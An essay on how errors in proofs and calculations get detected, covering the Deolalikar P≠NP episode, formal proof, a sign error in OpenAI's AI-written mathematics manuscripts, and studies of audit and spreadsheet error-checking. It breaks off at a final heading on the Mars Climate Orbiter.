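In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, sent a 102-page draft to a group of specialists. According to *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd*, a later book chapter about the episode, it leaked onto a blog on 7 August. The next day, in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?*, Lipton (2010) called it a long, well-written paper by a serious researcher who clearly knew the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts.

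Deolalikar studied random puzzles like 3SAT but with nine or more conditions in each clause. When there are enough clauses, the solutions to these puzzles fall into a huge number of widely separated clusters. He argued that a fast algorithm could produce only simpler sets of solutions, so no fast algorithm could solve these puzzles.

Doubts of both kinds appeared under Lipton's post that evening. At 8:41 a reader predicted that the argument would turn out to rule out only a certain class of fast algorithms. Eighteen minutes later the computer scientist Ken Regan questioned one step. Just after midnight Cristopher Moore, who works on random puzzles of this sort, asked about XOR-SAT, though he said he had "next to no comprehension of the paper". In that variant, each clause fixes whether an odd or an even number of its conditions must hold. The clauses are therefore linear equations in an arithmetic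 where 1 + 1 = 0. A computer can solve them quickly by eliminating one variable at a time, even though random XOR-SAT puzzles have the same kind of clusters.

Deolalikar replied, in an answer Lipton published on 11 August, that XOR-SAT does not undermine his proof because its linear structure gives its solutions a short description. A reader objected that 3SAT might also have a short description that nobody had found yet. Deolalikar would then be assuming that 3SAT is hard in order to prove it, the same circular reasoning as in the earlier defence of a 2SAT proof. The objection did not necessarily refute the proof. A comment below *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) relayed Dimitris Achlioptas's point that solutions of XOR-SAT are linearly related, whereas those of SAT should be independent. A proof could in principle use that difference, but readers could not find where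 this one did.

The computer scientist Ryan Williams showed more directly that the shape of the solution set cannot determine whether a puzzle is hard. He started with any solvable puzzle and one of its solutions. For each variable that the solution sets to true, he swapped "true" and "false" throughout the clauses. The solution set keeps the same shape, with the same clusters and distances, but setting every variable to false is now a solution. An algorithm that tries only this setting is right on every puzzle altered in this way, and also on every unsolvable one. An argument based on shape alone would therefore imply that these trivial puzzles are hard. Williams said that such objections were not rigorous because they did not identify where the proof failed. Tao allows people looking for errors to raise objections of this kind.

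Deolalikar had relied on a theorem, partly due to Neil Immerman, that a certain logical language can express exactly the problems in P. To make the analysis manageable, Deolalikar restricted the language and claimed that the restrictions did not reduce what it could express. The decisive objection to a specific step arrived on 12 August in a letter from Immerman, which Lipton (2010) published in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar’s Proof?*. Immerman identified two false assertions behind Deolalikar's claim. The restricted language covers only part of P, so the argument could show at most that 3SAT lies outside a smaller class. The first reader to comment had guessed this four days earlier. Tao remarked that the letter fitted the problem people had been detecting indirectly through XOR-SAT.

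Deolalikar responded by removing some of the faulty logic and claiming a simpler route. This moved attention back to the overall strategy, where Tao found a confusion between two notions of a "short description" of the solutions, one that allows extra helper variables and one that doesn't. A fast algorithm guarantees only the first kind, but the argument for hardness seemed to be about the second. According to Tao, Deolalikar had really just proved that the two notions differ, which can be done in half a page.

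In a comment on Lipton and Regan's *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (2010), Tao compared Deolalikar's paper to the blueprint of a revolutionary car. The logical errors were like faulty wiring in the engine, which the inventor proposes to fix by installing a different engine. The XOR-SAT objection was like finding that a car built to the blueprint would run just as well on tap water. Deolalikar's reply amounted to saying that everyone knows cars can't run on water.

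Aaronson bet heavily at the start against Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*, Aaronson (2010) came to see 2SAT and XOR-SAT as perhaps the central issue. The simplest sanity check for any attempted proof that P ≠ NP, he writes in *The ethics of scientific betting*, is to ask why it fails for these problems. On this view, someone with a real proof should be able to explain at once why it fails for XOR-SAT. By 16 August the blog Computational Complexity (2010) was urging Deolalikar to retract. A month later, a comment below Lipton's (2010) *An Update on Vinay Deolalikar's Proof* quoted Deolalikar as saying that a revised manuscript fixed all the issues, but no such draft had appeared by mid-2011.

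The XOR-SAT objection came more than three days before Immerman's letter, from someone who had barely read the paper. This only partly supports Tao's claim about speed, because Regan and others were questioning the right part of the proof from the first evening. Tao's claim about repair is better supported. Deolalikar could offer to replace the logic, but the XOR-SAT objection applied to the new version too. Tao also said the two lines of attack helped each other, since the errors in the logic led people back to the top level of the argument.

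### Ten signs, and whether they favour insiders

Aaronson wanted a way to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed breakthrough is worth reading. His ten signs include tests of both the mathematics and its author.

| Sign that a claim is wrong | Mainly tests |
|---|---|
| 1. The authors do not use TeX, the standard typesetting software | Style |
| 2. They do not understand the question | Both |
| 3. The approach seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps false | Mathematics |
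| 4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result | Mathematics |
| 5. Firm claims have become vague by the end | Both |
| 6. The paper has technicalities but no new idea | Both |
| 7. It does not build on earlier work | Both |
| 8. It spends a lot of space on standard material | Style |
| 9. It dwells on practical or philosophical importance | Style |
| 10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Mathematics |

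Signs 3 and 4 are versions of Tao's global error. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on what a certain kind of algorithm can do, and later used it to reject, without reading them, papers that claimed to break the limit. He calls sign 10 the slipperiest of the ten and often the decisive one. He compares it to being driven blindfolded around Boston for twenty minutes by a friend who then says you are in Beijing. You may see street signs in Chinese, but you never crossed an ocean. The verdict depends heavily on the judge. One commenter thought that a correct 2002 paper on testing for prime numbers would have failed this test, though Aaronson disagreed.

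One objection to signs 1, 8 and 9 is that they reward people who already know how mathematicians write. Aaronson sees the danger of elitism, so he leaves authors' names out of the list. But typesetting and tone give some of the same information as a name. A commenter called the TeX rule narrow-minded and said it would have excluded thinkers such as Frege and Feynman. experimentalmath.info's *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) goes further and counts it against a paper if the author thanks no genuine expert, which is close to a direct test of whom the author knows.

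Aaronson defends the TeX rule on the grounds that it works. He informally estimates that it catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, perhaps because people who don't learn a field's tools often haven't learned the field. But almost any rule looks good when nearly all the claims are wrong. According to a guess in the same experimentalmath.info post, a big claim from an unlikely source has at most a 5% chance of being right. At that rate, 950 of 1,000 such claims would be wrong, and the TeX rule would flag 570 of them. If it also flagged 10% of the 50 correct ones (an invented figure), 99% of the papers it flagged would be wrong. But so would 95% of papers flagged by tossing a coin. Among the papers that passed the TeX rule, 89% would still be wrong.

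So the objection seems right about signs 1, 8 and 9. They may help a busy person choose what to read first, and Aaronson proposes them only for that, but they are poor evidence about a theorem. Deolalikar's paper did well on style, but its argument failed on XOR-SAT. Signs 3 and 4 are much fairer to outsiders, because the author can answer them. Anyone with a proof about 3SAT can show the line that fails for 2SAT, whatever software they use.

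### The smell of an argument

Tao says mathematicians have a sense of smell for bad proofs. No list fully captures this sense. Klowden and Tao compare it with the "code smell" that makes programmers suspect a deeper fault, and they cite Aaronson's signs as examples of a bad smell.

A proof smells good partly because it seems to explain something. The reader can see which part resolves the main difficulty, which parts are new and which are routine. Klowden and Tao explain why this should be evidence of correctness as well as good writing. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the proof has a clear strategy for isolating the main difficulties and resembles arguments that have worked before, someone can probably repair a local error without changing the strategy.

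That seems plausible for papers by people, in whom good intuition and correct detail tend to go together. It is a weaker guide to AI-written proofs, which can lack the usual smell. Klowden and Tao also worry about the effect on human work. In some fields papers now routinely exceed a hundred pages, referees do not always check every line, and readers rely on smell more than they should. They add that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with little checking and are very suspicious of surprising ones, even correct ones. A reader who relies on smell will therefore tend to miss errors in proofs of results that everyone expects to be true.

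### Farmer's cross checks

*A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (Farmer, 2018) describes a more explicit way to test a theorem, called a cross check, which compares a new result with independently established facts. Farmer cites the logician Georg Kreisel for the view that cross checks prevent errors better than carefully checking the proof does.

Farmer gives four examples of such tests. A mathematician can check that a similar proof yields a similar theorem, which is the positive version of looking for a parallel argument that proves something false. The mathematician can test a theorem about every member of a collection on special members, such as the empty set or a constant function. The mathematician can also verify a "dual" statement that should hold if the theorem does, or a geometric version of an algebraic result.

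Testing special cases is particularly good at catching a misstated theorem, which a check of the proof can miss even when a computer does the checking. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is easy to misstate. Klowden and Tao note that its usual wording takes the natural numbers to start at 1. If someone enters the theorem into a proof checker with 0 allowed, it becomes false, and trying 0 reveals the error immediately, since 0<sup>*n*</sup> + 1<sup>*n*</sup> = 1<sup>*n*</sup>.

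A failed cross check can mean that the theorem is wrong, but Farmer says it can also mean that the mathematician has not understood something well enough, and that looking into it sometimes leads to a discovery. Farmer would like mathematicians to record these checks next to the proof, so that they can repeat the checks if someone later changes the theorem. Mathematicians rarely do this now, so there is no good count of how many false theorems such checks have stopped.

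## The case for trusting only a check of every step

Mathematicians' intuition for errors is least useful when everyone expects a result to be true, and some mathematicians conclude that only a check of every step deserves trust.

1. A whole-answer check compares a conclusion with what the checker already believes.
2. A conclusion that the checker believes will therefore pass, however bad the argument for it.
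3. Bad arguments for believed conclusions are common.
4. So whole-answer checks let many bad arguments through, and only a check of the steps can stop them.

The first premise is too broad, because some checks of a whole answer test the argument as well as its conclusion. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but they can still expose a bad proof of it by checking whether the same argument would also show that 2SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, since 2SAT is known to have one. This only works if there is a false statement similar enough to the theorem that the same argument would prove it too.

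The third premise is a factual claim, and some evidence supports it. The weakest part of the argument is the word "only" in the conclusion, because people who check steps also have beliefs about where the steps should lead.

### Belief bias

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave students arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They told the students to assume that the premises were true and to accept the conclusion only if it had to follow. One argument had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

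Over three experiments, the students accepted these shares of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Psychologists call this effect belief bias. The students rejected 90% of the bad arguments when they disbelieved the conclusion, but only 29% when they believed it. Disbelief also raised the share of good arguments they rejected, from 11% to 44%. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argue that belief mainly changes how readily people object and has little effect on their ability to tell good arguments from bad. Other psychologists dispute this, but either way the students accepted most of the bad arguments whose conclusions they believed.

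Among the students who thought aloud as they worked, those who started from the conclusion showed more bias than those who started from the premises. This counts slightly against testing a conclusion before reading its proof, as some mathematicians do.

The experiment doesn't support having people check the steps, though. The students had to judge whether the conclusion followed, which is a step check of a very short argument, and belief still distorted their judgment. If the result also applies to experts, it is a reason to give the steps to a checker that has no beliefs about the conclusion. How far it applies to experts checking proofs is unclear, since the students were not trained logicians and a three-line argument is not much like a proof.

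### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border have different colours. The English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and then put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. Otherwise, he had to recolour part of the map.

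Kempe's proof correctly handles a missing region with four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and green regions that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain never reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing region. If it does, the chain and the missing region form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side of the ring then frees blue.

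When a region's five neighbours use all four colours, one colour appears twice, and Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps to remove it. Each swap is safe by itself, but the two rings that make them safe can cross, and then doing both can give two adjacent regions the same colour. Heawood (1890) published a map of 25 regions on which this happens.

Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, just not by Kempe's method. Testing the theorem on examples would never have exposed the mistake, because the theorem is true. Looking for a false consequence would probably have failed too. Some maps on a doughnut's surface need seven colours, so a proof that also worked there would have to be wrong. Kempe's flawed proof passes this check because it doesn't work on a doughnut. It relies on some region having fewer than six neighbours and on every ring cutting the surface in two, which are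 true of flat maps but need not be true on a doughnut.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time. Kempe had been right that the theorem was true, but he had missed most of the difficulty of proving it.

### The Italian school

The Italian school of algebraic geometry, led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. Around 1900 its members produced a classification of surfaces that was largely correct, although some of the proofs had gaps. They had excellent intuition for how a typical surface behaves, and they often relied on that intuition where a proof also needed to cover atypical surfaces.

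Later the same habit produced false theorems. In 1946 Severi published a proof that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree 6 with 65 nodes. By the mid-20th century outsiders struggled to tell which of the school's results had real proofs, and Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others rebuilt the foundations of the subject.

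This case is stronger support than Kempe's for trusting only a check of every step, because some of the conclusions were wrong. It also suggests that agreement among experts adds little evidence when they have learned the same intuitions from each other.

### How often published proofs are wrong

The best count comes from George Bergman's reviews, which Lamport went through to support the estimate that a third of papers contain errors. In the first batch of 51 papers, 17 had errors but only 8 had incorrect results. By his 84th review, Bergman had reported errors in 28 papers and incorrect results in 11. The errors in the other 17 were in the proofs, so even a perfect test of every theorem would have caught at most 11 of the 28 faulty papers (39%).

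The papers were all in one field, ring theory, and the counts depend on guesses about what each author believed. To exclude typos, Lamport counted a false statement as an error only if the author had thought it was true. He takes some comfort from having classified the first 51 reviews the same way twice, about 25 years apart, but he decided one borderline case so that the second total would match the first, which weakens this evidence.

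The essayist Gwern Branwen draws a similar conclusion from anecdotes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, which is that results are usually right even though their proofs are usually wrong. In one anecdote, the publishers of David Hilbert's collected papers found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took three years. She could repair every paper without a major change to its theorems except for a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians later showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. In another anecdote, Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, remarked that most new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were plain wrong.

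Anecdotes like these probably exaggerate how often the result survives. People retell the story of a bad proof when the theorem is famous, and famous theorems are mostly true. They may never tell the story of a false lemma in a minor paper. Bergman's reviews are less prone to this bias and show a much more even split, with about four incorrect results for every six results he did not fault but whose proofs were faulty. Still, both sources support the premise that bad arguments for true conclusions are common.

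### Why Hales and Voevodsky turned to formal proof

Thomas Hales came to formal proof through his work on the Kepler conjecture, which almost nobody doubted. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. The calculations took about 2,000 hours of computer time (Hales 2013, *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*). Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations.

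The referees could not use the conclusion to judge whether the proof was correct, because they would have expected a faulty program to reach the same one. Hales started a project in 2003 to write a formal proof, and his team finished it in 2014. During the project they published a list of errors in the original text, none of which overturned the theorem.

In a formal proof, every inference has to follow one of a few fixed rules, and a small program checks each one, so nobody can write "clearly" in place of an argument. Readers no longer have to trust hundreds of pages and a mass of special-purpose code. They still have to trust the small program and the statement of the theorem, because a formal proof of the wrong statement is useless.

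Hales also describes a computer search that shows why a result can need a check of every step. A projective plane of order 10 is a pattern of 111 points and 111 lines in which any two points share exactly one line and any two lines share exactly one point. Clement Lam and colleagues ran a search equivalent to about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer, and in 1989 reported that no such plane exists. A program with a bug that skips some cases could easily give the same result. Lam called the finding "only an experimental result" and asked for independent verification. In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright and colleagues (2021) got the same answer in a form that other people's programs can check, and found inconsistencies in earlier searches.

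Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, had a more personal reason for wanting every step checked. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he describes a paper he wrote in 1993 that several groups studied in seminars and used in their own work. While lecturing on it in 1999 and 2000, he found that a key lemma was wrong and could not rescue it as stated, though a weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for his purposes. He concluded that a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if its author is trusted and it resembles arguments known to be correct. That resemblance is also one of the things that make a proof seem right to an expert.

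Voevodsky's other experience gives less support to the view that only steps matter. He and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1991. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample, but he could not find the mistake in their proof, so it was unclear which side was wrong. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013, when he accepted that it was false. Simpson's counterexample, a check of the whole answer, had revealed the error 15 years earlier, but Voevodsky did not act on it because nobody had pointed to a bad step. Both experiences led him to want a computer to check his proofs, though the second could just as well have led him to take counterexamples more seriously.

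### The wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of one wrong sign (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

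One of the withdrawn papers was about the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. Roughly, the conjecture is that when a shape is defined by polynomial equations, certain features that mathematicians can detect with calculus always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Features that come from such smaller shapes are called algebraic. The paper claimed that features called Weil classes are algebraic on a family of eight-dimensional abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the doughnut. André Weil had suggested in the 1970s looking among these classes for a counterexample to the conjecture.

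The claim was unsurprising by 2026. Mathematicians had proved that Weil classes are algebraic in dimension 4 and, for the corresponding "split" family, in dimension 6. Markman (2025) ends an account of the six-dimensional case by asking about dimension 8 and above. People who believed the Hodge conjecture would have expected a positive answer in dimension 8.

The usual checks of the whole answer were of little use here. The result is not a number whose size can be estimated, and there was no known counterexample. Extending the argument to more abelian varieties would only have produced more cases of a conjecture that may well be true. One promising test was to see whether the proof applied equally to some doughnut-like shapes that polynomial equations cannot define. Claire Voisin showed in 2002 that a version of the conjecture fails for these shapes, so a proof that covered them would be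 wrong. But a proof can use the polynomial equations everywhere it should and still contain a wrong sign, much as Kempe's proof depended on the flatness of the map and was still wrong.

A single wrong sign can invalidate a result. If two terms in a calculation should cancel, a wrong sign adds them instead, and any conclusion that depends on their total being zero no longer follows. The error is easy to miss in a long paper because the line containing it looks like all the others.

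The error spread because the other two manuscripts assumed the construction was correct. This also happens in papers written by people. Two of the eight incorrect results in Bergman's first batch were wrong because they relied on two other faulty papers that Bergman had reviewed. Such errors could matter more in a large release, where many of the results are new and some depend on each other. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions rests on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time.

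About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, according to Leech and colleagues, but presumably none of the three withdrawn papers had one. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign, and if OpenAI had formally proved any of the three theorems another way, it could have used that proof to repair the paper. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI withdraws papers it cannot fix. OpenAI had warned readers that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers in the release.

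OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. Together with the three withdrawals, that is 17 of 722, or 2.4%. This counts only the problems people found very quickly, so it is weak evidence of how many errors the papers contain. The withdrawal left the claim about dimension 8 without that proof, but did not show that the claim is false.

### If the claim was true anyway

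People who trust their sense of the whole have a good reply to much of this. Kempe was right that four colours are enough, and nearly all of Hilbert's theorems held up. If experts keep reaching true conclusions through faulty proofs, something other than the proofs must be guiding them, and it seems to work rather well.

The reply is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the claim is true and has other evidence for it. A mapmaker in 1885 could safely have bought just four inks. When Heawood refuted Kempe's proof, the theorem lost one source of support, but there was still no known map that needed a fifth colour. Similarly, someone who was 95% sure of a conjecture before a proof appeared can go back to about 95% when the proof fails.

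But 95% confidence in each result is too low for work that relies on many of them, because the chance of an error grows with each result, just as it does with each step. If ten independent results are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. So formal proof matters most for results that many others will use.

The reply also fails when other people need the argument itself. The two dependent manuscripts in OpenAI's release used a construction from the argument, so they would have failed even if the claim about dimension 8 was true. Experts tend to have a much better sense of whether a famous conjecture is true than of whether a technical lemma on page 40 is. Voevodsky's lemma was false as stated, although the theory he had built on it survived.

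And sometimes the claim is false. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps given by polynomials. It says that such a map can be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian, which measures how the map stretches space around each point, is never zero. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes a history of the problem in which one mathematician published three wrong proofs, another accepted a wrong proof in a review, and a third used the conjecture as an established fact. By August 2026 someone had disproved it, as *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) mentions in passing. (Some of the failed proofs covered only maps in two variables, and a counterexample with more variables would leave that case open.)

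An unchecked proof can also shape the intuition experts later use to judge other work. Mathematicians had wondered since 1947 whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. According to an influential 1996 paper, it could not have one. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced one found with the company's AI model Claude, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI has formally proved a version of the statement that one exists. Mathematicians now think the 1996 paper was wrong, and Kakaes suggests in *Transformation* that it was arguably one reason they had struggled to find the structure. Before the 2026 announcement, anyone who checked a claimed construction against the accepted view would have had a published reason to reject it.

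## Which errors each kind of check finds and misses

Testing only the conclusion of Kempe's proof would not have exposed its error, because four colours are enough. The mistake in the analysis of the Hartford roof was in the bracing the designers assumed, so rechecking only the arithmetic would have missed it. On the third view of checking, cases like these are typical, so people should use both kinds of check.

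Two well-chosen examples don't establish this, however obvious it sounds, because both kinds of check could also miss the same errors. A small slip in a long calculation may leave the answer plausible and look like the lines around it, as the wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscripts apparently did. Measuring how much the checks overlap requires counting errors and recording what caught them. Researchers have done some of this counting in auditing and with spreadsheets.

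### Totals and single entries in an audit

An auditor gives an independent opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and must use both kinds of check. In an analytical procedure, which older papers call analytical review, the auditor estimates what a total should be and compares the estimate with the books. In a test of details, the auditor picks individual entries and compares each with an invoice, a contract or a bank record.

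Suppose a company paid 200 people an average of £40,000 last year and gave everyone a 4% rise halfway through this year. If staff numbers have not changed, average pay this year should be 2% higher, so the wage bill should be 200 × £40,800, or £8.16 million. The auditor also needs a threshold, the largest gap between the books and this expected figure that they will accept without an explanation. The threshold depends on how big an error would matter to people who rely on the accounts, and on how uncertain the expected figure is, since overtime or a few resignations could easily move the true wage bill by £200,000.

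The table shows what happens if the difference between a correct wage bill and the expectation follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the expectation | Threshold | Correct wage bills flagged | Wage bills wrong by £500,000 flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| £200,000 | £250,000 | 21% | 89% |
| £200,000 | £400,000 | 5% | 69% |
| £100,000 | £250,000 | 1% | 99% |

Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed errors, whereas a more precise expectation reduces both. The auditor might get one by estimating each department separately or by using monthly staff numbers. Those numbers should come from outside the accounts department, because an expectation built on the records being checked would repeat any errors in them.

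Tests of details have different weaknesses, since auditors rarely have time to check every entry. The US National Academies describe two uses for samples here: finding out how often staff broke the company's own control procedures, and judging whether the recorded balances of many items are materially wrong. Suppose the auditor picks 60 of 5,000 invoices at random. If 100 of the 5,000 contain a £200 error, the sample has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. The total would reveal nothing, because the errors add up to at most £20,000. But if a clerk has entered a single £500 invoice as £500,000, the sample has only a 1.2% chance of including it, while the total is too high by almost half a million. (Auditors usually look at the largest entries as well as a random sample, and so would probably find this one.)

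The errors an audit test can find also depend on where it starts. An auditor who starts from the ledger and checks each entry against the paperwork can find recorded payments that never happened, but not bills that nobody entered. To find those, the auditor has to start from something outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and look for the matching entry.

Hylas and Ashton (1982) studied 281 errors that had required adjustments to financial statements in 152 audits. Analytical review and discussions with the client gave the first sign of a large proportion of them. Important causes included inexperienced client staff and problems of timing, such as putting a sale in the wrong year or leaving out a cost incurred but not yet paid. An unrecorded cost has no entry to test, so it makes sense that a comparison of totals or a conversation would catch it.

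The finding mattered commercially to audit firms. Messier wrote in *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors* that competition for clients was forcing firms to find more efficient methods, and that these had to detect errors as well as the old methods did unless auditors were willing to accept more risk.

But a record of what first signalled each error is a poor measure of what each procedure adds. If a comparison of totals and a test of details would each catch the same 50 errors, whichever the auditor runs first gets credit for all 50, and the other appears useless. Analytical procedures are quick and often come early, so the count probably overstates what they add.

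Caster, Massey and Wright point out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that most studies of this kind count only the errors that auditors detected, and assume that these accurately reflect the errors that exist. A kind of error that both procedures are bad at finding will therefore look rare.

Computer simulation avoids this problem, because the researchers know where all the errors are. In a later study, *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, Law and Willett simulated two types of error and counted the misses and false alarms of a set of analytical procedures. The procedures performed worse on noisier data, but a more detailed model of how the data arose seemed to make up for some of the loss. The wage example shows the same pattern. However, the study is only as realistic as its simulated accounts.

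Comparing totals catches many errors in ordinary audits, but these studies don't show how many of them a test of details would have missed. Auditors also seem to do better than the engineers Hanson interviewed, who seldom found a mistake because a number was absurd, probably because auditors start with a specific figure in mind.

### What people miss when they read every cell

Spreadsheets are easier to study than company accounts because a researcher can plant errors and then knows how many there are. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to inspect it, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups only pooled what their members had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

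Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, got almost the same result without any meetings. They combined the corrections of every possible set of three students who had worked alone, and found that each set would have corrected 81% of the errors on average. If people missed errors independently, three inspectors who each find 63% would find about 95% between them, so inspectors must tend to miss the same errors.

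The 63% is fairly typical. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average of 60% across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 people. But the rate varies widely by kind of error. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), inspectors find close to 90% of errors only when these are simple slips in short formulas, such as a typing mistake or a reference to the wrong cell. They find a far smaller share of logic errors, omissions and slips in long formulas.

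An older study by Allwood shows the same ordering when people check their own work. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports that Allwood observed students solving mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. The students caught 83% of their mistakes in carrying out a calculation, 48% of their mistakes in choosing a method, 25% of their higher-level mathematical errors and none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps made up 9% of all errors but 29% of those still there at the end.

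Omissions are hard to find because someone checking a spreadsheet cell by cell sees only what is there. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, gives the example of a company that has ten important costs but lists only nine in its spreadsheet. Every formula can be right, and the forgotten cost is unlikely to have left a blank row. In two experiments in which people built spreadsheets from a written description, omissions made up 31% and 53% of the errors.

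A whole-answer check can find an omission if the missing item is large compared with the uncertainty in the expected total. If a spreadsheet should contain ten equal costs, leaving one out makes the total 10% too low. An accountant who can predict the total to within 3% would notice, but an estimate that is only accurate to within a factor of two wouldn't reveal the omission. To find smaller omissions, the inspector needs a list of what the spreadsheet should contain. Checking against this list is still a step check, but the steps come from the original task instead of the finished work.

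One experiment seems to contradict all this. Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience, and also tested 11 error-finding programs on it. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, give the full results, which include these:

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
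|---|---:|---:|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula does its operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

People found the omitted variable more often than any other error, probably because the formula was still there to read, and a reader who knew what it was supposed to calculate could see that something was missing. A cost with no row at all is nearly invisible because there is no formula to read. "Omission" therefore seems to cover at least two kinds of error.

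The results also support combining checks with different weaknesses. People almost never noticed the date problem or the number stored as text, while the software often did. But human review and the software are both step checks, so the results only indirectly support adding a whole-answer check.

Planted errors may also differ from the errors people actually make. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own while projecting a company's income. Each of 44 other students inspected one spreadsheet, and together they found 54 errors (56%). They found 69% of the errors made in entering a correct plan, but only 48% of the errors in the plan itself, which made up most of the total.

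The software was almost useless on these errors. Five students who knew where the errors were ran two programs on the spreadsheets and judged whether the programs had usefully flagged them. They counted 5 useful flags out of 970 opportunities, all reported by one student. In an earlier study with planted errors, the best of four programs had found 84%. Most of those planted errors were of the kinds that such software looks for, whereas a wrong plan may not be visible in the cells.

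A study of 50 real business spreadsheets by Powell, Baker and Lawson suggests the opposite, since software and automatically drawn maps revealed about four fifths of the errors found. But the inspectors ran the software first, spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and did not talk to its authors. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the inspectors missed many planning errors. As with the audits, the method used first gets the credit, and errors that nobody finds are not counted.

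### Looking over the results

In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko compares looking over a spreadsheet's results for reasonableness to a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little or nothing. It leaves people confident either in their own skill, because they found a few errors, or in the spreadsheet, because they found none. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko says there is no evidence for supporters' common claim that a glance will at least catch the worst errors, and that the little research there is suggests people are poor at recognising even serious ones.

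This seems to conflict with the audit evidence because the two groups are doing different tasks. An auditor who expects wages of £8.16 million can compare that figure with the books. Someone looking over a new spreadsheet often has no such figure, because the company never did the calculation before it had the spreadsheet. Panko describes the lack of an independent right answer as perhaps the most serious problem in testing generally.

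Panko still thinks people should look over the results, since it takes almost no time, but says they should not stop there. Inspection takes much longer. Aurigemma and Panko put a commercial inspection at about 50 hours each for a team of three to five people. A company with thousands of spreadsheets can't do that for all of them, so many will get only a glance. The evidence suggests that the glance is more useful if someone first writes down what the total ought to be.

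### Mars Climate Orbiter and a factor of 4.45

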